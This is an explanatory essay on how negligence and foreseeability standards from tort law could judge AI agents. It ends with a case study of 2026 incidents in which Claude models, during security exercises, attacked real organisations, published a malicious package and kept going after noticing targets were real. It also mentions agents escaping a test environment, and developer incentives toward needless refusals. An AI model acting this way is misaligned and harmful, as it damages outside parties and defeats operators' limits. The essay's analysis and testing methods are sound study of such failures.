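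*Roe* shows how the steps overlap. Somebody at the hospital had probably cracked the ampoules by handling them carelessly, and without those cracks the men would not have been paralysed. Denning thought that duty, causation and remoteness often raised the same question, which was whether the consequence was within the risk that the negligence created. The foreseeable result of jolting an ampoule was the loss of some anaesthetic, since anyone would expect a later inspection to catch a crack. Paralysis was outside that risk, so the hospital was not liable for it.

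At the time, an older case, *Polemis* (1921), supported the opposite conclusion. Dockworkers had carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The court held the charterers liable even though nobody could have anticipated the spark, because a falling board could foreseeably cause some damage and the fire was a direct result.

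The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, rejected this rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*. The crew of the *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil spread to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The oil had also done minor, foreseeable damage by fouling the wharf's slipways.

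Under *Polemis*, the fouled slipways would have been enough to make the defendant pay for the fire. The Privy Council thought it unjust that a trivial fault could lead to unlimited liability. It also objected that if one careless act did the same unforeseeable damage to two people, but also did some foreseeable damage to one of them, only that person could recover for the unforeseeable part under *Polemis*. The Privy Council held instead that a defendant is liable only for damage of a *kind* that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

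A defender of *Polemis* could reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and that it should be the careless party rather than the innocent one. The result of the new test also depends on how the court describes the damage. The damage in Sydney was foreseeable as "damage to the wharf" but not as "damage by fire", the narrower description that the Privy Council chose.

The later case about the same fire went the other way because the evidence was different. The owners of two damaged ships persuaded the court that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have realised it might catch fire. The wharf owners had a reason not to argue this in the first case. Their own men had been welding above the oil, so if the fire was foreseeable, they had been careless too, which at the time would have defeated their claim.

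Only the kind of damage has to be foreseeable, not its extent. If the database agent carelessly destroys records that turn out to be worth 5,000 units instead of 500, the supplier can't limit the claim to 500 by saying it expected ordinary records.

Luck therefore still matters a great deal. Negligence law judges conduct ex ante, but as the Privy Council put it, there can be no liability until someone has suffered damage. Of 100 careless patches, each with a 1% chance of causing damage (*p* = 0.01), about 99 give nobody a claim, although all 100 fell short of the same standard.

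### Liability for what nobody could foresee

Under *strict liability*, a defendant has to pay even if they took all reasonable care. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner did not know about the shafts and had not been personally careless, but he was liable because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped.

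Strict liability sometimes still requires foreseeability. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that, even under *Rylands*, a defendant is liable only if they could have foreseen that kind of damage. Nobody at the tannery could have, so the claim failed.

There are several arguments for strict liability. Whoever profits from a risky activity should arguably bear its losses, and a manufacturer can spread them across its customers through prices or insurance. Victims may also find it nearly impossible to prove what went wrong inside a factory or a neural network. Economists add that under negligence law a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has no reason to do less of a dangerous activity.

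The database example shows why strict liability doesn't imply that anyone chose badly. At *p* = 0.00001, a supplier that has to pay for every loss would still skip the backups, because they would cost far more than they saved, and would add 0.005 units to the price of each patch instead. The main argument against strict liability is that developers might abandon useful products if the losses are too large or unpredictable to insure.

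### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

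A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. So an agent that destroys records is not automatically defective, and courts will have to decide how much reliability users can expect from it. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

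A company that lost its business records could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for damage to data they do not use for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim.

Foreseeability matters again under the *development risk defence*, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time can include the whole period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. Developers who keep updating their software may therefore have to keep up with new research.

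This is harder to satisfy than the standard in *Roe*, where Dr Graham had to know only what competent anaesthetists generally knew. The European Court of Justice held in 1997 that the 1985 version of the defence requires manufacturers to take account of the most advanced knowledge available, whatever is usual in their industry, as long as it was accessible when they marketed the product. An adviser to the court said that a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to find, for example, research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

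How the defence will work for AI is uncertain. Developers know that language models sometimes act in unexpected ways, but often can't predict when. An English court faced a similar problem in a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C. Suppliers had known that some blood carried the virus but had no test to tell which. The court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. If courts treat AI agents the same way, a developer could not rely on the defence merely because nobody could have predicted a particular failure.

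Member states may also keep existing national rules that make manufacturers liable despite the defence, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product if these serve the public interest and are proportionate. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the old directive. The same undiscoverable defect could therefore lead to compensation in one country but not in another.

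### Who is liable when an AI system causes harm?

An AI system has no legal personality and nothing to pay damages with, so present law holds people and companies liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

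An employer is normally liable when an employee is negligent at work, as the Chesterfield hospital would have been if Dr Graham had been at fault. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because it requires a negligent employee. A court would usually look at how the company tested the agent, what it allowed the agent to do and how closely it monitored the results. Some scholars have instead proposed comparing the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable AI.

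Liability and misalignment therefore do not always occur together. Suppose the supplier knew that its agent's monitoring tool sometimes reported a damaged database as healthy. The supplier could be negligent for leaving the tool in place, even if the agent did exactly what its operator would have wanted given the information the agent had. Conversely, an agent that knowingly risks damaging the records may be misaligned, but nobody owes compensation if the patch works.

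A court may be able to find negligence without deciding why the agent acted as it did. If the supplier should have made backups compulsory, the supplier is liable whether the agent skipped one because it didn't care about the records or because it misread the log.

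## What should an AI system be expected to foresee and check?

A reviewer who wants to judge an agent itself needs to decide whether it was careful, even if a court does not. Under the reasonable-agent standard, the answer depends on what the agent is compared with. Most published proposals come from tort lawyers, who mainly ask which people and companies should pay, but many of their arguments about this comparison also apply to judging a system.

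### Comparing an agent with a person

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that a company might escape liability by using AI, because liability often depends on intent and they think present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They propose objective standards, like the one that judged the owner of the hayrick by ordinary prudence rather than his own best judgement. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would be responsible, and in general they could not lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

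Not everyone agrees that AI agents lack intentions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense that matters, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. This dispute matters less for foresight, because a standard of reasonable care applies whatever the agent intended.

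Ayres and Balkin's rule about replacing human agents suggests comparing an AI agent with a professional. An operator who would otherwise have hired a database administrator can fairly expect the agent to be as careful as a competent administrator. The comparison also matters before anything goes wrong. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses designing AI agents to obey human laws, since agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. If those laws include the duty to take reasonable care, the designer needs some idea of how careful a reasonable agent would be.

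Ramakrishnan sees two weaknesses in judging an AI system by comparison with human professionals. First, the comparison becomes circular once the professionals use the system themselves. Suppose nearly all competent doctors rely on one model to diagnose an illness, and the model gets a patient's diagnosis wrong. If the test is whether the model makes more errors than doctors do, the model can hardly fail, because most of the doctors' errors come from it. Second, a general-purpose agent may have no human counterpart. If an assistant that runs a whole house malfunctions and the house burns down, it is unclear which profession to compare it with.

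People and AI agents also find different things easy. A human administrator might reasonably decline to read 10,000 lines of logs before a routine patch, but an agent can read them in seconds. Ayres and Balkin warn against comparing a language model with a journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate before they publish and language models do not work that way. That objection is weaker for an agent that can open files and search the web, and if anything we should expect such an agent to investigate more than a person would.

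### Comparing an agent with other AI systems

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, proposes a standard that changes as technology improves. He argues that suppliers are probably strictly liable for the harm their machines cause, while a person who causes the same harm is liable only if negligent. This discourages companies from replacing people with machines, even where machines are safer. He would therefore judge a machine's act by the negligence standard if its supplier can show that the machine is safer than a reasonable person. He argues for the same rule change in *Reasonable Robots* (2020).

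Abbott would also judge humans against computers once computers are safer than people and practical to use. Suppose a driver travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. The driver would be liable if the same car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, even if a reasonable human driver could not have stopped in time. Abbott argues that it makes no difference to victims whether a person or a computer ran them over, though this standard may seem unfair to someone who did their best. He makes exceptions for cases where automation was unavailable, far too expensive, or ruled out by something more important, such as a regulation that requires a human.

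AI systems would then have to meet the standard of other AI systems. A court could compare a self-driving Audi that hit a child with the stopping distances of self-driving Volvos. Abbott mentions that the comparison might be with the customary, average or safest technology, and the choice can decide the case. Suppose five competing agents read the same crash log, and they skip the backup in 70%, 60%, 55%, 20% and 2% of runs. Three of the five usually skip it, so skipping is customary, and an agent that skips it in 50% of runs does better than those three. But that agent does worse than the average, which is about 41%, and far worse than the safest agent.

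The customary standard could let an industry excuse its bad habits, as *Bolam* could let doctors excuse theirs. But it would be harsh to fault every agent except the safest, especially if the safest one is slow or expensive. A reasonable compromise is to compare the agent with others the operator could have obtained for a similar price. Even this standard would not fault an agent for overlooking a danger that every available system overlooks, which could well happen if developers train their systems on similar data.

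Whatever an agent is compared with, the reviewer should compare how each performs in the situation the agent faced. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a human driver in general but only half as safe on ice. If a human driver crashes on ice, the car's overall record is little help in judging whether she drove badly. Similarly, a database agent might have an excellent record on routine patches but handle crash logs worse than its competitors.

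### Comparing a model with itself

A reviewer can also show the evidence from the trajectory to the same model in fresh runs and ask whether it would be safe to patch without a backup. If the answer is "no" in 95 of 100 runs, the model was capable of foreseeing the danger. Something stopped it from doing so during the task, such as the task's length or the weight it gave to finishing quickly.

However, asking the model whether a patch is safe suggests that it might not be, and the agent had no such hint at the time. The reviewer should also show the model the same evidence and ask only what to do next.

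A model's own behavior can't be the standard for judging it, because a consistently careless model would always pass. Comparing a model with itself is most useful for diagnosing a fault that another comparison has already found. If a competent administrator would have made a backup and the agent did not, a reviewer can use a fresh run of the same model to find out whether the agent was able to see why a backup was needed.

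### How specific does the foresight have to be?

A harm can be foreseeable even when the details of how it happens are not. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a care-home robot that helps elderly people stand up and adapts to each person's preferences. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way just as someone starts mowing the lawn outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Although nobody could have predicted that a lawnmower would matter, anyone could have foreseen that a lifting robot that adjusts its own force might sometimes use too much.

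Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the path to it was new, complex or obscure, and says that accepting this would misplace responsibility. He wants courts to decide whether a developer owes a duty by using broad categories that favour claimants. Courts would still examine the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, suggests that courts ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm given how the system is used, and whether a human can override it. A developer who knows that a system is unpredictable can foresee that it may do something harmful, without knowing what.

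Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, is more doubtful that doctors, financial advisers and others who use AI to help them make decisions can foresee its errors. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't see, so a doctor may be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, whereas anyone can see the error when a system mistakes a bus for a dog. Greater care would not prevent the doctor's error, and negligence law does not hold people liable for what they could not have prevented. AI might then reduce the number of injuries while leaving the remaining victims with nobody to sue.

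Selbst's argument is about users, and the system may be able to foresee things its user can't. The argument is also weaker for the database agent, because a person who reads the crash log can see what the agent should have done. But it suggests that holding an AI to a human standard may be too lenient when the AI does work that no human understands.

Describing the harm very broadly creates the opposite problem. Almost any action might cause some harm, so an agent that had to guard against every harm it could describe would never finish anything. The expected-outcome standard helps because it adds up the probabilities of all the ways the harm could happen. Suppose a patch could destroy the records in 300 different ways, each with a probability of 0.00001. No single one justifies a backup, but together they give a probability of about 0.003 and an expected loss of 1.5 units, which is more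 than the 1 unit that a backup uses. An agent that dismissed each danger separately would be careless even if it estimated every probability correctly.

### What information counts?

What an agent should have known is easiest to judge when the information was in front of it. If the trajectory contains a crash log, the agent had the log, though the reviewer should consider how prominent it was. Missing a warning in the last message is harder to excuse than missing one line among thousands read hours earlier.

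An agent also has knowledge from its training. Dr Graham's excuse in *Roe* was that the textbook warning of invisible cracks had not yet been published. A model that has learned from nearly every medical textbook has a much weaker excuse than a doctor who has read only some of them. But a model can fail to apply a fact it has learned, so the reviewer can ask it whether patching a database soon after a crash could destroy records. If it answers yes and explains why, it had the knowledge and failed to use it. If the danger became public only after its training ended, the reviewer has to ask whether the agent should have looked it up.

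It is harder to say how far an agent should trust information its developer supplies. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible because the database its developer attached contains that mistake. To decide whether the model was negligent, a court would have to ask whether the model had reason to distrust the database, or even the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks clearing the model should not absolve the developer, who may have been negligent in choosing the database.

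He also imagines a user who tells one of a company's models things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks another of the company's models a question whose answer could help her harm herself. The second model has no access to the first conversation, so it may be blameless. But the company could have arranged for its models to share the warning. A model's access to information is partly a design decision, and a reviewer who examines only the model's trajectory will not see who made that decision or why.

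If an agent lacked information it could have obtained, the question is whether the harm was foreseeable, even if the agent did not foresee it. Trusilo and Danks apply this test to AI developers in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024). They point out that someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will happen. The test does not specify how much effort an agent must put into looking for the missing information.

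### When is a check worth making?

Suppose the agent can run a check that uses 0.1 units and reveals for certain whether the database is in its rare state. The agent can then make a backup only when it needs one. It always pays for the check and pays for a backup with probability *p*, so its expected loss is:

0.1 + (*p* × 1)

Without the check, its expected loss is 500*p* if it skips the backup and 1 if it makes one. The table compares the three policies.

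| Probability of the rare state | Skip the backup | Always back up | Check, then back up if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.10001 |

At *p* = 0.01, the check cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.11. At *p* = 0.00001, it uses 0.1 units to save less than 0.005. Checking beats skipping when 0.1 + *p* < 500*p*, or *p* is above about 0.0002, and it beats always making a backup when *p* is below 0.9.

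An easy check can therefore make the standard stricter. When a backup was the only precaution, an agent could rightly skip it if *p* was at most 0.002. With the check available, an agent that takes neither precaution at *p* = 0.001 is at fault, because its expected loss is 0.5 when it could have been about 0.1. An agent that always makes a backup at *p* = 0.01 is safe but wasteful.

A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If the check never raises a false alarm but misses the rare state 10% of the time, the expected loss from checking at *p* = 0.01 rises to 0.1 + 0.009 + 0.5 = 0.609, which is still better than always making a backup. If it misses the rare state 20% of the time, the expected loss is 1.108, so the agent should make a backup without checking. Even after a clean result, the probability of the rare state would be slightly above 0.002, so the agent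 would still need the backup.

If the agent underestimates *p*, the comparator can supply a better figure. Suppose experience with thousands of databases shows that one summary page in ten hides a risk of 0.01. The overall risk is then at least 0.001, and a check is worthwhile. A competent administrator might have learned from experience that these summaries are unreliable, but an agent starting a fresh run might not know this unless its training or instructions included it. If only the developer had the figures, the developer was responsible for passing them on, and the reviewer should not fault the agent for lacking them.

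Some checks can also burden or harm other people. An agent that asks the operator a question interrupts her, and one that opens a private file to see whether it matters may do harm just by looking. A careful agent stays within its permissions when it investigates. If it can't find out what it needs to know that way, it should ask, take a precaution that covers both possibilities, or leave the task unfinished.

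### When does ignorance excuse?

Suppose the agent did not open the log when it should have, and then patched the database unaware of the danger. Culpable ignorance would not excuse the agent, but philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable.

In a 1983 article, Holly Smith divided cases of culpable ignorance into two stages. The first is a *benighting act*, in which a person fails to learn something they should have learned, or makes it harder to learn later. In the second, their ignorance leads them to unwittingly do something wrong. In her example, a doctor who has not kept up with his medical journals gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. A recent article would have warned him of the danger.

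The database agent's benighting act was relying on the summary page. The reviewer can find that step in the trajectory and ask whether opening the log was worthwhile given the information available then, rather than judging the patch by what the log turned out to contain. This also places the fault in relying on the summary page, since patching without a backup may have been sensible given what the agent believed by then.

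Gideon Rosen, in articles from 2003 and 2004, argued that tracing ignorance back in this way makes blame very rare. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance came from an earlier failure for which they are also to blame, such as failing to check. If they did not realise they ought to check, we have to ask whether they are to blame for *that* ignorance, and so on. The regress stops only at a moment when they knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that such a moment occurred.

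In an AI agent, the regress soon goes back further than anything the agent did. The agent may not have opened the log because it did not realise that summaries omit things, and it did not realise this because of how it was trained. From that point, only people could be at fault. Porter traces responsibility for unforeseen harms to the people who chose to delegate a task to an autonomous system, even if they had no control over what it did later. She holds that they are also blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk to others.

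George Sher rejected the starting point of Rosen's regress. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. Distracted by misbehaviour and an administrative muddle, she forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious. She never knowingly did anything wrong, yet most people would hold her responsible. Sher argues that people can be responsible for an unwitting lapse if they had evidence that they were doing wrong and should have recognised it, but failed to because of attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them who they are.

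Sher is more convincing about Alessandra, but his account does not help much in deciding whether an AI is misaligned. Nearly everything a model does comes from dispositions it acquired in training, so his last condition would cover poor skills as well as bad aims. Alessandra, for example, may forget the dog even though she loves it. Rosen's test is too narrow. An agent that knew it ought to open the log and chose not to would probably be misaligned, but so might one that never considered the log because it gave no weight to other people's records.

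A reviewer can look for the cause of the lapse without settling the question of blame. An agent that fails the reasonable-agent standard has acted carelessly, but this shows misalignment only if the agent left the log unopened because it cared too little about what the log might reveal.

### Lack of care or lack of skill?

Developers can investigate this by *resampling*, or running the model repeatedly from a chosen point in the trajectory to see how often it acts the same way. If the agent leaves the log closed in 3 runs out of 100, the original run was an unusual slip. If it does so in 95, it has a stable tendency, and developers need further tests to explain it.

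A developer can test whether an agent checks facts that affect its own task more often than facts that affect others by writing two versions of the same task. In one, the log warns that the patch may fail to install, which would make the agent fail at its assignment. In the other, the log warns that the patch will install but may destroy a customer's records. Both versions should give the agent a similar hint about what is at risk, and opening the log should take the same effort. If the agent opens the log in 90 runs out of 100 when its own task is at risk but in only 30 out of 100 when the customer's records are, it can notice a reason to check and act on it, but does so less often for other people.

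That result is strong evidence of a lack of care, but inexperience could also explain it. Developers often reward agents for completing tasks, so an agent may have had much more practice at spotting threats to its task than threats to bystanders. The developer could test this by training the agent on a few examples of threats to bystanders. If the agent then checks for new kinds of harm to others, the problem was probably inexperience. If it learns to check only for the particular harms in the examples, it may be avoiding penalties instead of protecting people.

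The developer can also tell the agent about the danger and see whether it makes a backup. If the agent's only problem was failing to discover the danger, it should make the backup once told. If it still doesn't, the developer should check whether it knows how to make one and understands what the records are worth. If it does, it is probably giving the customer's loss too little weight.

| Checks for its own task | Checks for others | Makes a backup once told | Most likely explanation |
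|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | Usually | An unusual slip, or a danger that was hard to notice |
| Seldom | Seldom | Usually | Poor skill at checking |
| Usually | Seldom | Usually | Too little concern for others, or too little practice |
| Usually | Seldom | Seldom | Too little concern for others |

An agent may act well when told of a danger without caring about the harm. If its training excuses every unforeseen loss, it has a reason not to open the log, and a reason to make a backup if it learns of the danger anyway. Similarly, in a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, participants chose between a slightly larger and a slightly smaller payment for themselves, without knowing which choice was better for another person. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half did not.

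A developer could copy that design by making the check effortless. If an agent still avoids the check when only other people are at risk, effort can't explain its behaviour. It would be even clearer that the agent was avoiding the information if it closed a log that had opened automatically, or asked a colleague not to tell it what the log contained.

These tests show a tendency but do not prove why the agent acted as it did in the original run. Reviewers also need to guard against agents recognising that they are being tested. Still, a pattern across many versions of a task is much better evidence than the log of a single run.

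### Could a strict standard make agents too cautious?

Agents that are required to check may check everything. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and only one could destroy the records, with a probability of 0.01. Checking before every step uses 20 units and prevents an expected loss of at most 5. A person who has to answer an agent's constant questions may also start approving everything without reading it, which would make the important questions useless.

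Ayres and Balkin give a reason to worry less about strict standards for AI than for people. The law sometimes judges people by what they actually understood, because a stricter standard might deter them from doing innocent or valuable things. In the United States, prosecutors must prove that someone who made threats online understood that they were frightening people, since speakers might otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI programs have no individual autonomy or political liberty to protect and are not afraid to speak.

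This removes the concern for the agent's own freedom, but excessive caution also harms the people who use the system. Training that penalises every loss can make a model too cautious even if the model feels no fear. Ayres and Balkin accept a version of this point when they say that defamation law should adapt to AI without discouraging useful innovation. Ramakrishnan likewise prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to others.

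He also describes how judging models by their own carefulness could distort developers' choice of precautions. A developer that wants to prevent misuse of a dangerous capability could train the model to refuse whenever a user seems suspicious, or it could verify users' identities before giving them access. If the developer is liable for its model's negligence, it has some incentive to rely on refusals, even where identity checks would prevent at least as much misuse. Legitimate users would then face more refusals than necessary.

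The standard can discourage both recklessness and needless caution. For each choice, a developer can calculate how far the agent's expected loss exceeded that of the best available option. Going ahead without a check at *p* = 0.01 is worse by 5 − 0.11 = 4.89 units. At *p* = 0.00001, an unnecessary check is worse by about 0.095 and an unnecessary backup by 0.995. An agent penalised by these amounts in training would learn to avoid needless checks, but it would learn much faster to avoid reckless patches.

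Developers often won't have the estimates of *p* that the calculation needs. Where they are unsure, it makes sense to require checks mainly before actions that are hard to undo or that affect people who did not agree to the risk, and to let the agent make small, reversible mistakes. An agent that misnames a temporary file can rename it, so there is little point in having it ask first.

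## How did the standards apply when Claude models broke into real systems in 2026?

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises that should have had no connection to the internet. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test set-up, but six weeks later it called the models' actions misaligned. By then it had revised its view of what the models believed and should have worked out, though the damage in the cases it had first reported was the same.

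Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a secret piece of information, the flag, on another machine. Breaking in is the assignment. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not tell it which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live. In its July report, Anthropic described three break-ins:

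- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get the flag from its intended target. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and in four separate runs it attacked that company and took data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a login that one of them leaked to get into a security firm's systems.
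- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost contact with its target and went looking for another. It broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised that the organisation was real.

### A reasonable mistake?

On 30 July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It reasoned that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't clearly show that something has gone wrong. Anthropic also saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

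On this account, the models resemble the database agent whose faulty monitoring tool showed a healthy database. If everything on the network is simulated, breaking in harms nobody and is what the operator asked for.

The company had searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated a hack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Each Claude model, by contrast, worked alone and used a connection that was already open.

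Some facts in the July report did not fit its verdict well. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it wasn't, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. It looked for a phone number to register an account, and tried unsuccessfully to get money to pay for one. Anthropic thought a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise. It added that the model's conduct fell short of ideal whatever the model believed.

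### Why did Anthropic change its verdict?

A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents reflected two alignment problems as well as an operational one. The full reassessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September. In it, the company called the models' actions misaligned and gave the two problems names:

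- *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing.
- *Recklessness* means a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic also withdrew its claim about what the models had believed. It had based the claim on their written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" from that reasoning alone, and said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

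Anthropic still qualified its criticism, noting that the models pursued only the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. It saw the behavior as a more severe form of problems it had already seen rather than a new kind of misalignment.

The July verdict in effect used the belief-relative version of the expected-outcome standard and took the models' own statements as the record of their beliefs. In the September assessment, Anthropic also examined whether those beliefs fitted the evidence and whether the models would have behaved differently without them. To answer the second question, it resampled the models from points partway through the original trajectories, often after editing what they had just seen.

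### Could Mythos 5 tell that the internet was real?

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response that the original model's commands had received, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three of its actions, or about 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

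The gap probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the evidence looked real, and they saw it without the rest of the run's context, which included a false assurance that there was no internet access. An agent given that assurance should start out sceptical that the evidence is real. Anthropic also suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations.

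But initial scepticism should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the assurance leaves a 5% probability that the internet is real, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the probability to about 10%, five independent signs to about 63%, and ten to about 98%. The signs may not have been independent, since a good enough copy of the internet would produce all of them. But continued doubt would then require assuming that somebody had built such a copy and that this was likelier than a mistake in the network settings, which is hard to defend. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation once it was online, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent as well as biased.

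Researchers paused the run at several points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of 1,881, only about 15% did, and the rate later fell close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been growing. The rate jumped back to about 40% after the model's earlier history was reduced to a summary for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated context was sustaining its belief that the systems weren't real.

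The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but an honest report of a belief shouldn't depend on the audience at all.

When the model admitted a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or cut back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when challenged.

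Mythos 5 fails the expected-outcome standard even by the beliefs it stated in that exchange. At a 5% chance that the target was real, continuing made sense only if solving the exercise was worth more than a twentieth of the harm of attacking a real target. At 1%, it had to be worth more than a hundredth. A flag in a practice challenge is worth very little compared with the harm of putting malicious code on strangers' machines, so Mythos 5 would have passed only if it had been almost completely certain that it was in a simulation.

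### What would have stopped Mythos 5?

If a false belief caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have made the model attack less. Anthropic tested this by going back to two points before the model had done any harm and editing the previous step to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example by adding details of real or fake security certificates. It then let the model continue for five turns.

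At the later point, when the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs with the realistic details, compared with about 11% without them. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever details it saw. In one run it noted that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

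This shows that the possibility of a real target made little difference to Mythos 5's choices. Mythos 5 may not have known the target was real, because a model can write that a target *might* be real without thinking it probably is. When Anthropic asked about real-world impact at the end of these runs, the model acknowledged it in 17% of answers after realistic evidence, 10% with no edit and 3% after fake evidence. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap.

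It worked much better to add a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, the model never went on to publish its package by the original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. This counts in its favour, since it was apparently trying to avoid real targets. But careful agents rarely get evidence as strong as that added line, and the reasonable-agent standard requires them to act on weaker evidence.

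In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model at different points before a harmful action that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. It looks more like losing track of instructions while absorbed in a task than like waiting for an excuse to ignore them. Operators have reason to worry about either, since an agent that forgets a boundary after three steps can't safely work alone for a day.

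### The model that stopped

The research model's target went offline because the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model then reasoned at length and ran several experiments to find out whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that the network was a sealed replica.

The model got some conflicting evidence, such as implausibly fast replies. Even so, a separate copy of the model classified 66% of the evidence from this period as pointing to a real internet, while the original had classified only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the error was not rare.

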